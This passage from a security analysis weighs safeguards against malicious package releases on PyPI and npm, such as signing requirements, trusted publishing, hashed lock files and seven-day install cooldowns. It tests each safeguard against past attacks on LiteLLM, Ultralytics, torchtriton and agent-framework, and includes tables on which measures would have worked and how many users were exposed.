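Maven Central's experience suggests that developers would comply with a signing requirement. Wider signing would also make missing signatures more informative. Among 1,654 hijacked npm packages, Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5% had published provenance or used trusted publishing before the attack. The rest had no such earlier evidence, so its absence during the attack could not have raised an alarm. The percentage is uncertain because about half of the packages with earlier evidence were hijacked in two large campaigns.

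One objection is that a requirement would make publishers dependent on a few companies. PyPI accepts trusted publishing from only four services, although it has been testing support for privately run GitLab servers since November 2025. A project that builds elsewhere would have to move at least its publishing step. At launch, a developer in the forum thread complained that even the manual method required GitHub Actions. PyPI has since extended attestations to all the services it accepts for trusted publishing and lets organisations register their own identity providers. The objection is therefore weaker than in 2024, but it still applies to individual volunteers who run their own servers.

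Mandatory signing would also make every project depend on Sigstore. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that could let an attacker turn one stolen identity token into permanent signing access, even though Sigstore's certificates are meant to expire within minutes. Voluntary signing has the same weakness, but if signing were mandatory, a Sigstore outage could also stop every project from publishing, including urgent security fixes.

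The extra work would be slight for a small project on GitHub, which can copy a standard workflow, but a framework with its own GPU servers and release scripts may have to reorganise how it publishes. npm accepts trusted publishing only from cloud-hosted runners, not self-hosted ones. If PyPI required signing and adopted a similar rule, projects that compile on their own hardware would have to pass the finished files to a cloud-hosted runner.

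Signatures can also give users false confidence. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, argues that registries can verify identity, but that this is often not what users need most. The npm data support this concern, since attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Signed packages may look safer partly because careful developers are more likely to sign. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from source and compared the results with the published files. On PyPI, their success rate was 39.9 percentage points higher for packages with attestations than for those without, even when they ignored the attestations and searched for the source themselves. Using the attestations added only 3.6 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from how these projects worked, and requiring other projects to sign would not by itself make them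 work the same way.

Rebuilding succeeded far less often for compiled packages, which machine learning depends on, than for pure Python ones. Users of compiled packages have few ways to check a wheel independently, so they would benefit more from a signed record of the build, provided the record covers compilation and not just the upload.

A middle option would be to let each project forbid unsigned uploads of its own packages. crates.io already has a setting that blocks uploads made with a stored token. Santos-Grueiro proposes that projects declare which pipelines may publish and that the index reject everything else. In a replay of past attacks, this rule blocked the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's rule. It also blocked 31 of 34 releases that had caused failed installations under pnpm's rule, and most of them had no attestation. Maintainers who chose the rule would therefore have to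 send even an urgent fix for an old version through the pipeline. Projects without a suitable pipeline could keep publishing as they do now, but their users would remain exposed to attacks that use stolen tokens.

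## Which safeguards would have stopped which attacks

A seven-day cooldown, which makes an installer ignore releases less than a week old, would have blocked every malicious PyPI release in the table below. A lock file with hashes would have blocked nearly all of them. Trusted publishing and attestation checks would have helped in fewer cases, mainly because some attackers published through the project's own workflow.

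The table assumes that each safeguard was working when the attack began, even if it did not exist yet. For example, pip had no cooldown setting before 2026. An attestation check here means accepting a file only if the project's usual release workflow signed it.

| Attack | Time online | Index priority | Trusted publishing, no stored token | Attestation check | Lock file with hashes | Seven-day cooldown |
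|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | About 5 days | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 12 h 24 min and 1 h | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | 8 h 27 min and 7 h 42 min | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 43 min on PyPI | No | No | No | Yes, on PyPI | Yes, on PyPI |
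| `agent-framework`, November 2026 | 45 to 55 min | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

### Index priority, trusted publishing and attestations

Index priority would have stopped only the `torchtriton` attack, where the genuine package was on PyTorch's index and the fake one on PyPI. In the other attacks, the malicious files were on PyPI under the project's real name, so the installer was already using the right index.

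Trusted publishing would have prevented the release of Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 if the project had also revoked its old token. It would not have stopped 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* that the attacker could still have published those versions without the token, because the compromised build itself had permission to publish. The same is true of LiteLLM's October release. The `torchtriton` attacker owned the name on PyPI and did not need anyone else's credentials.

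Replacing stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones would have given LiteLLM partial protection in March. The attackers would have had no stored token to steal, but the malicious Trivy scanner could still have requested a short-lived one if it had run in the publishing job. Microsoft has not said whether the attacker used a stolen token against `agent-framework`, so it is unclear whether this safeguard would have stopped that attack.

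Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI, which produced 41 malicious releases. If the projects had set the package index to refuse uploads made with a token, this would have blocked the 20 releases for which the attacker had only a token. It would not have blocked the other 21, which were published from hijacked accounts, because anyone who controls the account can change the setting.

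An attestation check would have rejected Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no attestation. It would have accepted the two earlier versions and LiteLLM's October release, because the real workflows had signed them. In March, LiteLLM's genuine releases had no attestations either, so a strict check would have rejected those too. The check would have caught `torchtriton` only if the user had configured it to require PyTorch's signature. Nobody has established whether Microsoft's genuine `agent-framework` releases have attestations.

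### Lock files with hashes

A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, including dependencies of dependencies, and a hash for each file. The installer hashes each file it downloads and, if the hash doesn't match, stops before any of the code runs. PyPI recommends creating a lock file with `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` or pipenv. `pip freeze` records versions without hashes, so it is not enough.

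A developer who installs from an existing lock file gets the versions recorded in it, whatever an attacker has uploaded since. This protection lasts only until the developer updates the file. A developer who updated it at noon UTC on 24 March would have recorded the hash of a malicious LiteLLM release, and the installer would then have accepted only that release. After PyPI deleted it, the next install would have failed unless a cache or company mirror still had a copy.

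The `torchtriton` entry is marked "partly" because people who use nightly builds renew their lock files often to get the newest code. The fake package was online for about five days, and a lock file renewed in that time could have included it.

A lock file covers only its own project, so it would not have stopped an editor plugin from installing LiteLLM on a FutureSearch engineer's laptop in March.

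The tools in a project's pipeline, such as LiteLLM's Trivy scanner, also need to be pinned to fixed versions. Version labels on GitHub can be moved to different code, so Schütze recommends referring to a workflow step by the hash of its code. In October 2026 GitHub began testing a lock file for workflows that also covers steps used by other steps. Even a pinned step can load something harmful if it downloads a script that can change or, as at Ultralytics, restores a poisoned cache.

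### Cooldowns in pip and uv

Both main Python installers now have a cooldown setting. In uv, the line `exclude-newer = "1 week"` in a project's settings makes it ignore anything uploaded in the past week. uv has accepted relative periods like this since version 0.9.17, released in December 2025. pip's equivalent is `uploaded-prior-to = P7D`, where P7D means seven days. According to Willison, pip 26.0 introduced the option in January 2026 but accepted only fixed dates, and pip 26.1 added relative periods in April.

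PyPI advises developers to set the cooldown for their whole machine instead of for one project. A machine-wide cooldown would probably have protected the FutureSearch engineer, because uv installed the plugin's dependencies.

A cooldown protects users if it is longer than the time from upload to removal. `torchtriton` was online for about five days, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked it, while a three-day cooldown would have let it through on the last two days. PyPI's example uses three days. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, adopted the same value as its default in July 2026, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). A one-hour cooldown would have been enough for `agent-framework`.

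For a cooldown to work, the malicious release must also disappear from the index the installer uses. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of malware detection, found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors. If a company's mirror keeps a bad release after PyPI deletes it, the cooldown only postpones the infection. Cooldowns in pip and uv don't cover container images, so they would not have protected people who fetched LiteLLM's `latest` image in October.

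Exceptions to a cooldown need care, particularly for machine learning. An installer can judge a release's age only if the index publishes upload times, and some indexes don't. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) describes how the security company exempted packages that came from such an index, along with its own internal packages. Anyone who wants today's PyTorch nightly build also needs an exception. In 2022, exempting the name `torchtriton` would have let the fake package in from PyPI. Exempting only PyTorch's index would have kept the cooldown on the PyPI copy, and uv now offers exemptions by index as a preview feature.

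A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt recounts that in May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a build tool, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but its version of pnpm was too old to support the setting and ignored it. The stolen credentials contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later. To guard against outdated tools ignoring the cooldown, Semgrep states a minimum uv version in each project.

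Delaying new releases seems to inconvenience most developers only slightly. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide gate that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, about six a day. The blocked downloads that Jurković examined were ordinary new releases.

### Estimating how many users an attack reached

A common way to estimate exposure is to multiply a package's normal download rate by the time the malicious version was online. Read puts `agent-framework` at almost 200,000 downloads a month. Assuming 190,000 downloads in a 30-day month, the rate is 4.4 a minute, or about 240 in the 55 minutes the malicious version was online. The attacker's collection service captured at most 50 requests.

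The LiteLLM attacks allow a better test because there are counts of the malicious downloads themselves. The October estimate uses the normal rate from March.

| Attack | Normal downloads per minute | Minutes online | Simple estimate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `agent-framework` | 4.4 | 55 | 240 | At most 50 captured requests |
| LiteLLM, March | 1,700 | 152 | 258,000 | 119,000 malicious downloads |
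| LiteLLM, October | 1,700 | 103 | 175,000 | 49,000 malicious downloads |

In March the simple estimate was more than twice the recorded number. It assumes that every download is of the newest version, but over half of LiteLLM's downloads that day were of older versions, presumably because users had pinned them. The inputs are also uncertain. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives 3.4 million downloads a day and about three hours online, which would make the estimate 425,000, more than three times the recorded number.

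The download rate was probably not constant either. FutureSearch's count for the first 46 minutes averages about 1,020 malicious downloads a minute. If PyPI counted the same way, the average for the remaining time was about 680 a minute.

Recorded downloads were 28% of the estimate in October, compared with 46% in March. More users may have pinned their versions or set cooldowns after the first attack. But LiteLLM's normal download rate may also have changed in those seven months, so the comparison is weak evidence that more users took these precautions.

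If 40 to 50% of `agent-framework` downloads were of the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, the expected number falls from 240 to between 96 and 120. That is still about twice the number of captured requests. Some downloads never led to the malware running, and the malware did not retry if sending failed. The attacker never reached the service's limit of 100 requests, so the limit does not explain the gap.

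### How long malicious releases stay online

The malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed were online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up for more than two and a half days. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. pnpm's default one-day cooldown is not strict, because it accepts a younger release if no older one meets the project's requirements.

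Woodruff had already argued for a seven-day cooldown in 2025. LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes his observation that attackers are usually discovered less than a week after they start exploiting a package. He also said that cooldowns were "not a panacea", because some attackers would evade detection.

### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware, suffer the attack and report it. If everyone waited, nobody would discover the malware until the cooldown ended.

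Two of the attacks support this objection. Victims were the first to report the Ultralytics miner, and Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* attributes the discovery of the March LiteLLM attack to a bug that crashed victims' machines.

But security companies download and scan new releases whether or not anyone else installs them. Researchers at Upwind were the first to report LiteLLM's October release, and reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of `telnyx`. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and produced only two false alarms for people to check.

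Scanners still miss many attacks. In three months, the detection system in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious PyPI packages that were missing from two major databases, OSV's and Snyk's. PyPI confirmed and removed all of them, but by then they had been downloaded 39,420 times. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* explains that scanners can recognise an attack only if they have a rule for its particular signs.

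If everyone waited to install new releases, attacks that only victims notice would probably take longer to detect. A seven-day cooldown leaves a wide margin for this delay. PyPI could have taken 60 times as long to quarantine LiteLLM in March, and the cooldown would still have worked.

Most projects were not delaying updates in early 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) adopted its cooldown. Of the general delays they set, 64.3% were seven days. One further repository misspelt the setting and got no delay. Dependabot and pnpm have since made short cooldowns the default, so the objection will matter more as users update.

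Nesbitt would prefer a shared, funded review service modeled on Debian, a Linux distribution that holds new packages in a separate area until they meet requirements on successful builds, dependencies and serious bugs. This would answer the free-rider objection better than a timer, because somebody would be responsible for checking new packages, but it needs money and staff.

### Late security fixes

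Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws. Real Python warns that AI-assisted analysis has made it easier to turn a published fix into an attack, so attacks can begin within hours of the fix's release. A user with a seven-day cooldown could remain exposed for a week, and a user with an old lock file could remain exposed for longer.

A cooldown on new releases also delays security fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, skip it for security updates by default. pip users can also switch it off for a single install. However, anyone who skipped the cooldown to get Ultralytics 8.3.42, the supposedly safe replacement for 8.3.41, would have installed the same cryptocurrency miner. An attacker could also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. It is safer to skip the cooldown only for a known vulnerability and one exact version, after somebody has checked the release.

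### What the known cases leave out

A seven-day cooldown does well against the attacks in the table because all of them were discovered within a week. Santos-Grueiro's cases are also biased toward discovered attacks, since an attack qualified only if a published report named the malicious versions. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon Web Services credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. No practical cooldown would have stopped it. Hijacked releases of popular packages are probably discovered sooner because more people use and scan them, but nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered.

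The table's conclusions also hold only if the attackers would have done the same thing against a better-protected target. If cooldowns become common, attackers can write malware that does nothing suspicious for two weeks. Adding malware to an old, trusted package is not enough to get around a cooldown, because the waiting period restarts with each release. Attackers may also switch to another route when one is closed. LiteLLM stopped storing a publishing token after March, and in October an attacker took over its release workflow instead.
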